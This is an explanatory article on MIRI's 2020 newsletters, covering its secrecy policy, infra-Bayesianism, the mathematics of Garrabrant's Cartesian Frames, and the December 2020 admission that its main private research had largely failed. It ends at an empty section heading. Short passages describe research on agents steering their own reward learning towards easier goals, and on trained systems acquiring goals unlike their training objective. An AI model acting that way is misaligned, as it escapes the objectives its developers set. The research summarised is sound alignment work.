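# What MIRI's 2020 newsletters reported about MIRI: Cartesian Frames, the plan to leave Berkeley and the December strategy update

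## MIRI, its newsletter and the research it published in 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Its staff worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) gives the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. MIRI (2019) described it more technically as understanding how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals.

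MIRI had 30 staff at the end of 2019. In its *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019), it announced five new research hires, with a sixth to come in February. Nate Soares was executive director and a senior researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, worked as a researcher, and he and Soares largely decided which research MIRI put most of its effort into. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, handled the budget and wrote the year-end strategy post. Rob Bensinger edited the newsletter.

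Most of the research was theoretical, and MIRI called its goal "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained this as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now handle. Soares thought that people's ideas about "optimization", and about "aiming" an AI at a task, were still similarly confused. On this view, solving MIRI's puzzles would let the eventual builders of AGI see what problem they had to solve, though it would not tell them how to build a safe one.

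### The newsletter

Bensinger put out twelve issues with 2020 in their titles. Issues sometimes appeared just after the month they were named for. MIRI's *March 2020 Newsletter* (2020) went up on 1 April and the April issue on 1 May, though the *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) came out on 29 May. Most issues opened with a paragraph or two on MIRI's largest piece of news, followed by a bulleted list, usually with a sentence and a link per item, of smaller MIRI news and of papers, posts and podcasts from elsewhere in the field. In the first half of the year, Bensinger mixed MIRI's items with the others. From the July 2020 issue on, MIRI's items came first and the rest followed under "News and links". The January 2020 issue and the *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also had a trial feature in which MIRI researchers commented anonymously on posts from the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical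 discussion.

MIRI's April and May 2020 newsletters led with news about money, and the June issue led with researcher Evan Hubinger's survey of alignment proposals. The August issue had no lead item. The September, October and November issues led with theory, and the December issue opened with bad news about MIRI's main research effort.

| Issue | What MIRI reported about itself |
|---|---|
| January | 2019 fundraiser closes at over $526,000 before most matching money; Hubinger posts on an oddity in how neural networks learn and on safe exploration |
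| February | Fundraiser total of $601,120 with matching; an outside logician reviews a MIRI-linked workshop and MIRI's application process |
| March | Transcript of a talk by researcher Buck Shlegeris; no other MIRI news |
| April | Largest grant to date, $7,703,750 over two years; two smaller grants; posts by Abram Demski and Hubinger |
| May | Anonymous gift of about $275,000; $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund; Demski on utility functions |
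| June | Hubinger's review of 11 alignment proposals; about $265,000 from another anonymous donor |
| July | Software engineer Blake Jones joins the research team; a journal accepts a paper by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel; three posts by Demski |
| August | Posts by Demski, Hubinger, Shlegeris and Scott Garrabrant; a conference paper by research associate Stuart Armstrong |
| September | "Embedded Agency" enlarged; "Radical Probabilism"; infra-Bayesianism introduced |
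| October | Cartesian Frames begins; fundraiser planned for 29 November; gift of $246,435 |
| November | Cartesian Frames complete; no formal fundraiser after all |
| December | Strategy update: less progress than expected, main research scaled back; $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed with *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024). By then, MIRI had made public communication and policy its top priority.

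### Research that stayed inside

The issues before December barely mention the programme MIRI began in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that people could align. Malo Bourgon's post for MIRI, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), calls these 2017 research directions MIRI's largest focus of the past few years. Readers heard little about them because of the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy that Soares had announced in November 2018. Under this policy, MIRI keeps most results internal unless it explicitly decides to release them, usually because it expects a specific safety benefit.

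Part of the reasoning was that publishing could be dangerous. Soares said a successful theory of alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, which puts guaranteed bounds on a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make calculations any faster. In that case, MIRI could publish everything. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. Publishing could then speed up the development of AI that nobody knows how to align. Soares saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind of insight one had.

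He also made a psychological argument. Researchers who knew that their ideas might be hazardous had begun to flinch away from having them, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. He doubted that outsiders were missing much, because Michael Faraday had filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism and most physicists did fine waiting for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

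The evidence for the flinching is what MIRI's researchers, including Soares, said about themselves. Soares said he was describing his beliefs, not trying to persuade anyone to share them. He also acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce feedback from other scientists, and leave donors unable to judge the work. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* later listed the policy among the plausible reasons for a weaker fundraiser, since several donors had told staff that they disagreed with it or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities.

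Bourgon warns in a parenthesis in the post that MIRI's public work is generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so the newsletter is a poor guide to that research. The names in the table support this. Kosoy and Armstrong were research associates, not staff researchers. Hubinger, who appears in most issues, had joined in late 2019 on the understanding that his own research would stay public by default. The 2017 research directions involved a lot of software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, but none of it appears in any issue. The closest trace of it may be the hiring of Jones, who had spent a long career on the Solaris operating system and the Oracle database.

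### Embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism

Bourgon named two pieces of public work as the year's most interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames is a mathematical framework for describing agents without a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel, is a theory of learning and decision for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

Both bear on what MIRI calls embedded agency. AI theorists often picture an agent as outside its environment, as a chess player is outside the board. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in. It is smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant had already written an introduction to these problems, "Embedded Agency", and expanded it in September. The new material included reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical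 facts, predicting rare catastrophes, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises for it.

Infra-Bayesianism addresses a problem for agents that are smaller than the world they reason about. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads probability over a list of hypotheses, each a full account of how the world produces observations, and shifts probability towards those that predict well. The strongest guarantees that this leads to good decisions assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. This assumption fails for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and possibly other agents that are more complex. Appel wrote up the remedy under the pen name Diffractor and, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems.

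The remedy is to let a hypothesis be incomplete. Take "every other bit is a 0". It says nothing about the remaining bits, so the theory represents it by the whole set of probability distributions in which every other bit is 0. In the simplest version a hypothesis Ψ is a closed convex set of distributions, called a credal set, and the agent scores a reward function *f* by the lowest average that any distribution *P* in the set gives it, with *x* running over the possible outcomes:

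$$V(f) = \min_{P \in \Psi} \sum_{x} P(x)\, f(x)$$

It then chooses the course of action whose worst case is best.

Diffractor gives a small example. Someone tosses a fair coin, the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails", and a reward follows. In an environment called COPY the agent gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says; when the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has no idea which environment it is in and no grounds for putting odds on it. If it does not randomise, it has four possible plans, with these expected rewards:

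| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The worst-case rule selects "always tails". A Bayesian would first have to assign probabilities to the two environments, and would match the coin if COPY seemed even slightly more likely than the other.

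Learning is harder to handle. Suppose the coin has landed heads. If the agent discards the branch in which it landed tails, "heads" now earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, "tails" earns 0 and 1, and the worst case is 0 either way. The agent is now indifferent, although before the toss it had calculated that "tails" was better. Kosoy and Appel fix this by carrying forward the expected reward from the branch that did not happen. For an agent that would have said "tails" on tails, that is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these added back and the heads branch counted at its original probability of one half, "heads" is worth 1 or 0.25 and "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75, as in the table. The full theory therefore adds a scale factor and a constant to each probability distribution in a set. The constant stores the value of the branches that observation has ruled out.

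The same approach handles Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle in decision theory. A predictor offers the agent a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Kosoy and Appel treat "predicted one box" and "predicted both" as two environments and add a rule that an agent who defies the prediction gets an enormous reward. The worst case is then always an environment in which the prediction was right. In that case, taking only the closed box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. Appel later wrote that this rule, which had looked like a hack in 2020, follows naturally from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

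Infra-Bayesianism is still an active research programme and a long way from practical use. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds on how much reward an infra-Bayesian learner gives up while learning. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm for one special case but showed that several slight generalisations of it are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them almost certainly does not exist. The first working agent came in May 2026. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, had agents choose repeatedly between two options, where the one with the higher reward sometimes carried a catastrophic penalty. When 99% of worlds held this trap but a Bayesian agent's initial estimate was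 1%, its median loss relative to perfect play was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds held the trap and the Bayesian agent's estimate was correct, its loss was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Newcomers may prefer Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which the 2020 sequence now recommends in its place.

### Demski, Armstrong and Hubinger

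Demski took a different approach to realizability in "Radical Probabilism," an overview of what good reasoning looks like without Bayesian updating. In a passage that Bensinger quoted in September, Demski wrote that a Bayesian needs the truth to be among the hypotheses to guarantee convergence, whereas a radical probabilist requires convergence without that assumption. Individual changes of belief may jump around, but the beliefs must eventually settle.

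The essay also discusses a gap in the usual case for Bayes' rule, which rests on Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Such arguments support the laws of probability at a single moment better than they support Bayes' rule for changing one's mind. Demski also applied Dutch books to decision theory, in "Dutch-Booking CDT: Revised Argument". Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it would cause, so in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place. A rival approach uses conditional probabilities, rating an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, and recommends taking one box. According to the July issue, Demski argues that causal theories must end up behaving the same as conditional ones. If that is right, a causal reasoner who continues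 to disagree is open to a sure loss. In the strategy update, Demski called this "a large-ish decision theory result".

Armstrong wrote the conference paper "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" with three DeepMind researchers. It is about an agent that learns what to value while it is acting. Such an agent can steer the learning towards goals that are easier to satisfy. The paper sets out when this is impossible and gives some methods for turning a learning process the agent can influence into one it cannot.

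Hubinger's review, "An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI", is the most accessible of these works and the furthest from the rest of MIRI's interests. All 11 proposals take current machine learning as given, while the 2017 research directions, which MIRI pursued in private for most of 2020, were an attempt to do without it. Hubinger judged each proposal by four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is one that people would want an AI to pursue, and inner alignment is whether the trained system pursues it. Training competitiveness is whether developers could afford to build the system this way when rivals use cheaper methods, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would be as capable as the rivals' systems. Hubinger called the review "probably my biggest project this year", and it appeared in the newsletter twice, in June and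 again as a paper in December.

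## Cartesian Frames: a mathematical description of agents without a fixed boundary

The usual mathematical model of an agent separates it from its environment and connects the two by two channels, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying observations back. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a general reasoner, has this form. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because AIXI assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

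Real agents are harder to divide from their surroundings. A speaker's output might be the movement of the mouth or the words that come out, and a football team is an agent whose players are agents too. Scott Garrabrant wanted a theory that depended less on where one draws the boundary and could compare different ways of drawing it. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he treats the split between agent and environment as a "frame" that someone puts on a set of possible worlds, and the same set can have many frames.

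The introduction appeared on 22 October 2020, and the twelfth and last post followed on 11 November. MIRI announced the sequence with Garrabrant's summary of it as "applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's".

Cartesian frames were meant to replace the two-channel model that AIXI relies on. They resemble the tables of game theory, in which each row is one player's strategy and each column is the other's, but each cell contains a possible world instead of payoffs. Garrabrant's reasoning follows that of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who showed how to infer which causal diagrams could have produced a joint probability distribution over some variables. Garrabrant starts instead from a table of options and outcomes, and tries to work out what the agent can control, what it can observe, which smaller agents it contains and what happens before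 what.

### Control and observation

Let *W* be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over *W* is a triple *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of ways the environment could be, and the dot is a function that takes an element *a* of *A* and an element *e* of *E* and returns a world, *a* · *e*. The definition does not give the agent inputs or outputs, and it does not assume that the agent persists over time.

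Garrabrant's main example is an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The agent cannot see the weather first, so it has two options, and the frame is a matrix with two rows:

| | Rain (*r*) | Sun (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (*u*) | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella (*n*) | *nr* | *ns* |

Here *ur* is the world where the agent has an umbrella and it rains. A property of the world is the set of worlds that have it, so "it rains" is {*ur*, *nr*}.

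A set of worlds *S* is ensurable if the agent has an option that leads into *S* whatever the environment is like. It is preventable if some option avoids *S* whatever the environment is like, and controllable if it is both:

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C)=\{S\subseteq W \mid \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E:\ a\cdot e\in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C)=\{S\subseteq W \mid \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E:\ a\cdot e\notin S\}$$

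$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C)=\mathrm{Ensure}(C)\cap\mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

A set is ensurable if it contains every entry in some row of the matrix, and preventable if it contains no entry from some row. "The agent has an umbrella", {*ur*, *us*}, contains the whole top row and nothing from the bottom one, so the agent controls it. "It rains" contains one entry from each row, so the agent can neither ensure nor prevent it. "There is an umbrella or it rains", {*ur*, *us*, *nr*}, is ensurable but not preventable. The only controllable sets are {*ur*, *us*} and {*nr*, *ns*}.

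Observation is about what the agent can make its choice depend on. A set *S* is observable if, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, the agent also has the option "*a*₀ if *S*, otherwise *a*₁". Formally, there must be an *a* in *A* such that for every *e* in *E*

$$a\cdot e=\begin{cases}a_0\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\in S\\ a_1\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\notin S\end{cases}$$

Rain is not observable in the matrix above because there is no row *ur*, *ns*, which would represent "carry the umbrella if it rains, otherwise don't". The agent can observe only the empty set and *W* itself, which give it no information.

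Now let the agent check the weather before it decides. This adds two conditional rows:

| | Rain (*r*) | Sun (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | *ur* | *us* |
| Never carry | *nr* | *ns* |
| Carry only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
| Carry only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* |

Combining the rain cell from any row with the sun cell from any other always gives one of these four rows, so rain is observable. Under this definition, observing rain just means having these conditional options, and it doesn't require eyes or sensors. The agent also gains two controllable sets, {*ur*, *ns*} and {*nr*, *us*}, because it can now decide whether its umbrella-carrying matches the weather. Garrabrant points out that one could just as well call matching and mismatching the basic options and "always carry" the complicated policy, since the matrix is the same either way.

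The definition of control is strict. If we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every entry in that column is the same world *m*. Every ensurable set then contains *m* and no preventable set does, so no set is both ensurable and preventable, and the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, meaning that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes.

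### Why no agent observes what it controls

In the four-row matrix, rain is observable but not controllable, and having an umbrella is controllable but not observable. Garrabrant proved that nothing can be both if *E* is nonempty.

Suppose *S* is both controllable and observable, and pick any *e* in *E*. *S* is preventable, so some option *a*₀ gives *a*₀ · *e* outside *S*. *S* is also ensurable, so some option *a*₁ gives *a*₁ · *e* inside *S*. Because *S* is observable, the agent has an option *a* that copies *a*₀ in worlds inside *S* and *a*₁ in worlds outside it. If *a* · *e* is in *S*, then it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is not in *S*. If *a* · *e* is not in *S*, then it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is in *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no such *S* exists.

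In the umbrella case, the impossible option would be "carry the umbrella if and only if I don't carry it". The condition on *E* matters because if there were no columns, every requirement about "all *e*" would hold trivially, so an agent with at least one option would both control and observe everything.

The theorem has some odd consequences. Merging the agent and the weather into a single agent gives a matrix with four rows and one column. This agent controls every set except the empty set and *W*, but it observes nothing of interest. Garrabrant explains that "observe" here means "can condition choices on", and an agent with enough control could always act to make its own observation false. A powerless bystander, with one row and four columns, controls nothing and observes everything, since an agent with a single option trivially carries out every conditional plan.

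### Comparing frames

To compare two frames over the same worlds, Garrabrant uses morphisms, which fit the agent of one frame into the game of another. A morphism from *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* back to *E*, such that for every *a* in *A* and *f* in *F*

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

The function *g* translates the first agent's options into the second agent's, and *h* translates the second environment back into the first. The equation requires that translating the option and translating the environment lead to the same world. When a morphism exists, *D*'s agent can copy any strategy of *C*'s agent, so it can ensure at least as much. A morphism that leaves every label unchanged maps the two-row umbrella matrix to the four-row one. There is none in the other direction, because "carry only if it rains" has no counterpart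 among the two rows.

Garrabrant takes a morphism from one frame to another as a sign that the second frame's agent is at least as strong as the first's. He warns, however, that an agent can be stronger either by having more options or by facing fewer possible environments, and that one can occur without the other. Some pairs of frames differ even though they have morphisms in both directions.

Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, and the morphisms are the standard ones. Garrabrant renamed the objects to mark the new interpretation. The existing theory already included ways to combine frames. In the sum of two frames, the agent picks which game to play. In the product, the environment picks, and the agent prepares a response to each game.

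The product gives a second test for observability. The umbrella frame splits into a rain frame, with the single column *ur*, *nr*, and a sun frame, with the single column *us*, *ns*. Their product is the four-row matrix. An agent that could already observe rain gets its original frame back, but an agent with only two rows gets four, which shows that it could not observe rain. The sequence gives eight definitions of observability and proves them equivalent.

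Two frames are equivalent if merging identical rows and identical columns turns them into the same matrix, apart from the labels. Adding the option "carry the umbrella and whistle" gives an equivalent frame as long as the worlds in *W* don't include whether the agent whistles. Equivalence therefore depends on how finely *W* describes the world. If *W* records only whether the agent ends up wet or dry, the two-row matrix has the rows (dry, dry) and (wet, dry). The four-row matrix has the same two rows once its duplicates are merged, so an agent that checks the weather is equivalent to one that doesn't.

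### Subagents and time

Game theory divides the world into separate players and has no good way to represent a player inside another player. In Garrabrant's definition, a subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options. Let *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) and *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) again. The agent of *C* is a subagent of the agent of *D* if there is a frame (*A*, *X*, ⋄) over *B* such that *C* is equivalent to the frame with options *A*, environments *X* × *F*, and outcomes

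$$a\cdot(x,f)=(a\diamond x)\star f$$

For a footballer, *a* is what the player does, *x* is what the teammates do, *a* ⋄ *x* is what the whole team does, and *f* is everything outside the team, including the opponents.

Subagents come in two main kinds. An additive subagent has fewer options, like an agent that has made a commitment. The two-row umbrella agent is what remains of the four-row agent after it has promised to ignore the weather. A multiplicative subagent acts as one member of a team. Divide the four-row agent into one part that decides what to do in rain and another that decides what to do in sun. The rainy-day part faces this matrix:

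| | Rain | Sun, other part carries | Sun, other part does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in rain | *ur* | *us* | *ns* |
| Don't carry in rain | *nr* | *us* | *ns* |

The other part's decision now belongs to the environment. A related operation, externalizing, moves some feature of the agent's decision into the environment and lets the remaining agent respond to it. Garrabrant uses externalizing to construct a notion of time.

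A frame does not represent time explicitly, but its options can be whole plans and its worlds whole histories. In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Yosef has eight plans, because there are two choices for the first digit and four ways the third can depend on the second. Zoe has four plans: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef cannot observe the second digit in this frame, because his plan includes the first digit, which he has to choose before Zoe moves. Externalizing the first digit gives a frame for the rest of the game, in which Yosef can observe the second digit. Its environments are the four possible combinations of the first two digits, and its options are the 16 ways the third digit can depend on them.

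Repeating this for each moment gives a series of frames, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. Garrabrant proved that along the series the agent never gains controllable sets and never loses observable ones. This fits ordinary experience, since people in a game can't change their earlier moves but have seen their opponents'. However, someone still has to specify which features of a history are settled by which moment, because the matrix alone doesn't contain that information. Garrabrant thought that much of the framework's value lay in its connection to time, which the sequence had only begun to explore.

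### Reception and open problems

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to the sequence. Shah wrote that people in AI safety had long talked about where to draw the line around an agent without a good formal account of it, and welcomed one that could be used to compare different lines. Shah judges this kind of theory by whether its main results can be explained without heavy notation. Cartesian Frames mostly met that standard, and Shah could reconstruct many of the arguments without reading the proofs. But Shah found the general definition of a subagent too unintuitive to include in the summary.

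Shah also warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. The framework assumes free choice, so before applying it to a deterministic system, one must first decide to model some part of that system as choosing.

Another limit is that observability is all or nothing. Removing the row "carry only if it is sunny" from the four-row matrix makes rain unobservable, even though the agent can still carry the umbrella only when it rains. This is awkward for Garrabrant's programme because one of its aims was to make inputs and outputs easier to approximate, yet the sequence's definitions are exact and can stop applying when a single option is missing.

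The framework describes what an agent could do, but not what it wants or how likely anything is. Garrabrant included goals and probabilities in a long list of open directions. The hardest item may be logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not yet finished a calculation. A frame needs a set of possible worlds, and it is unclear what world corresponds to a wrong answer in arithmetic. Garrabrant called this a major open problem. Another open question is whether deciding if a morphism exists between two frames is NP-complete, which would make it impractical for large frames. Garrabrant suspected that it is.

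Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, reviewed the introduction a year later and gave it a vote of +9. Pace had not understood the mathematics on the first few readings, but valued the idea that having more agency means being able to force more facts about the world to be true.

### Finite factored sets and later use

Garrabrant had hoped that a fair-sized group of researchers would come to use Cartesian frames as readily as the two-channel model. Some work followed. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, said in a comment on Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* that he had formalised the results in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. *Cartesian Frames* (September 2021), by Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, rewrites the material for philosophers and relates the framework to decision theory and formal epistemology.

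By then Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which he introduced in a talk in May 2021. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), host Daniel Filan presented them as a way to model how things depend on one another without taking belief or agency as basic. Cartesian frames, by contrast, take choice as basic.

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. The four umbrella worlds can be partitioned by the weather, by whether the agent has an umbrella, or by whether the umbrella matches the weather. Any two of these three partitions form a factorization. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one partition comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

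*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) uses this definition to infer order in time from statistics. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and whatever the weather, the agent makes the right choice about carrying an umbrella 90% of the time. Weather and umbrella are then correlated, but we cannot tell which comes first from a causal diagram with only these two variables. The method also considers a third variable, whether the umbrella matches the weather. Matching is independent of the weather but not of the umbrella, since the agent is right on only 79% of the days it carries one. If the independence is not a coincidence, the factors are weather and matching. The umbrella depends on both, so the weather comes before it. Garrabrant had wanted to consider variables that were not given in the data since the start of Cartesian Frames, which was meant to avoid assuming that the world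 comes already divided into variables.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) presents the later form of the theory as an alternative to causal graphs, one that also handles variables that determine each other exactly and variables at different levels of abstraction. It proves that two variables are independent in the structure itself if and only if they are independent in every probability distribution that respects the factors.

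Far fewer papers seem to use Cartesian frames directly. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts them as its basic model of an agent because they keep the convenience of a separate agent and environment while leaving the agent in the world. Other papers approach the boundary problem differently. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes where one draws the system's boundary, and leaves a precise mathematical construction of such frames to future work. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses a variant of AIXI, called joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions along with its observations, as if both were part of one stream of events.

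## The December 2020 strategy update and the money behind it

Garrabrant developed Cartesian Frames in public, but MIRI kept its largest programme of the period, the 2017 research directions, private. Outsiders know about it mainly from Nate Soares's November 2018 post and the short progress reports that followed. Soares wrote that the programme grew out of separate ideas from himself, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner around 2015.

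Soares described three aims. The most ambitious was to find new low-level foundations for optimization that would make an AI system transparent and alignable from the start. Modern machine learning instead relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The second aim was to find parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The third was to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any researchers had yet put into a computational environment.

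Soares worried that gradient descent selects for good results without determining what goals the system ends up with. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. He thought a trained AI might likewise acquire goals that differed from its training objective, and that a system built on existing principles would be too opaque to align. The new foundations had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent. He did not expect them to be as efficient, and wrote that MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon.

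The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, and often thought about their code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies expressions by what one can do with them. Soares believed this approach would let excellent engineers from many backgrounds speed up the research, whereas MIRI's older work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. He mentioned one by-product, a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem, the question of how an agent can justify building a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

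### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to stall soon. Some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually give them a way to work on every basic problem in aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks.

A year later, in a fundraising post from MIRI (2019), he reported that progress had been slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress", meaning that he felt less confused each week. For example, researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of what comes before what, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed that this groundwork had taken so long, but he expected exciting results on core alignment problems "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten people to its research team of 20 by the end of 2021.

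MIRI dropped that course in its strategy update of 21 December 2020. Soares wrote that the private work he had been most excited about was an attempt to develop practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. It had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

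Timing was part of Soares's reasoning. He wanted developers to build the first AGI systems on alignable foundations, so foundations that came after those systems would be too late, even though in most sciences a slow project that eventually succeeds is still worth having. If the work was going slowly enough, MIRI would do better to drop it and look for a plan that might finish in time than to spend hours trying to rescue it.

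The argument depends on how soon AGI will arrive, and Soares gave no dates. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. A reader who expected AGI much later could accept Soares's account of the pace of the work and still think he had stopped too early.

This failure gave MIRI no new reason to think that other groups' proposals would work, though they may have looked better by comparison. Its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals they had seen, and expected that MIRI's next projects would not resemble the ones popular elsewhere. The update did not explain why. Soares's 2018 post gives one reason, which is that systems trained by gradient descent are opaque. MIRI's failure to replace gradient descent did not change that. In 2024, MIRI added that most of the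 field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or in ways that assumed those difficulties away.

Some of the staff who had worked on the programme left because MIRI was moving away from the research that had particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the programme, and others moved on to new experiments. Bourgon gave no names or numbers. For the longer term, Bourgon listed three possibilities, which MIRI could combine. It might house a wider range of approaches that could inform one another, explore for a while and then commit to one entirely new approach, or carry ideas from the 2017 directions into later plans in a different form. MIRI did not yet know what most of its researchers would be doing a year later.

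### Softer words in the newsletter

MIRI opened its summary for the forum LessWrong by saying that the work had "largely failed". In its December newsletter, MIRI instead reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and said it was scaling back the work to look for approaches with better odds.

The newsletter was accurate, and it linked to the full post. But in December 2019, when MIRI was still planning to expand the programme, it could have written the same thing about slow progress. Anyone who read only the newsletter would have missed that the two people who largely set MIRI's research priorities had lost hope in their main project, and that staff were leaving because of it. Bourgon's opening paragraphs, which mentioned "limited progress", were closer in tone to the newsletter than Soares's verdict further down.

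### What an outsider could check

Nobody outside MIRI could examine the code or the theory, so outsiders had to judge the programme mostly by what MIRI said about it. MIRI's admission of failure is fairly credible, because a charity that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate how badly its main project went. Soares had also told donors to expect exciting results, and a year later he told them he had given up on the project.

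The diagnosis is harder to assess. If MIRI had carried out the work badly, another group might succeed with the same theory, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should try. Other researchers might have been able to tell which explanation was right by reading the work, but the update announced no plans to release it.

The earlier reports of progress have the same weakness. Soares conceded in 2018 that the evidence for MIRI's gains in understanding was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He trusted those arguments because he had a long-term picture of which small results should come first. Outsiders saw neither the arguments nor the demonstrations, and researchers can feel steadily less confused while pursuing an approach that won't work.

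In an online discussion of MIRI's secrecy, one commenter argued that donors should not fund people just because they say they are doing good things. The commenter suggested simpler explanations for the silence, including that MIRI had failed to produce anything publishable. Another commenter thought the secrecy policy was bad for recruitment and for the wider intellectual environment but was not worried that MIRI was abusing it.

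Funders had to rely on indirect evidence. Helen Toner, explaining a $100,000 grant to MIRI in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 grant report, called it "a challenging organization to evaluate", partly because so much of its research was private. Toner supported the grant because of the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and the acceptance of a MIRI decision theory paper by *The Journal of Philosophy*. Soares had co-written that paper, and MIRI had presented it at a workshop in 2017. The paper was good evidence of his ability but did not show how the private research was progressing.

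### A weak fundraiser and a record grant

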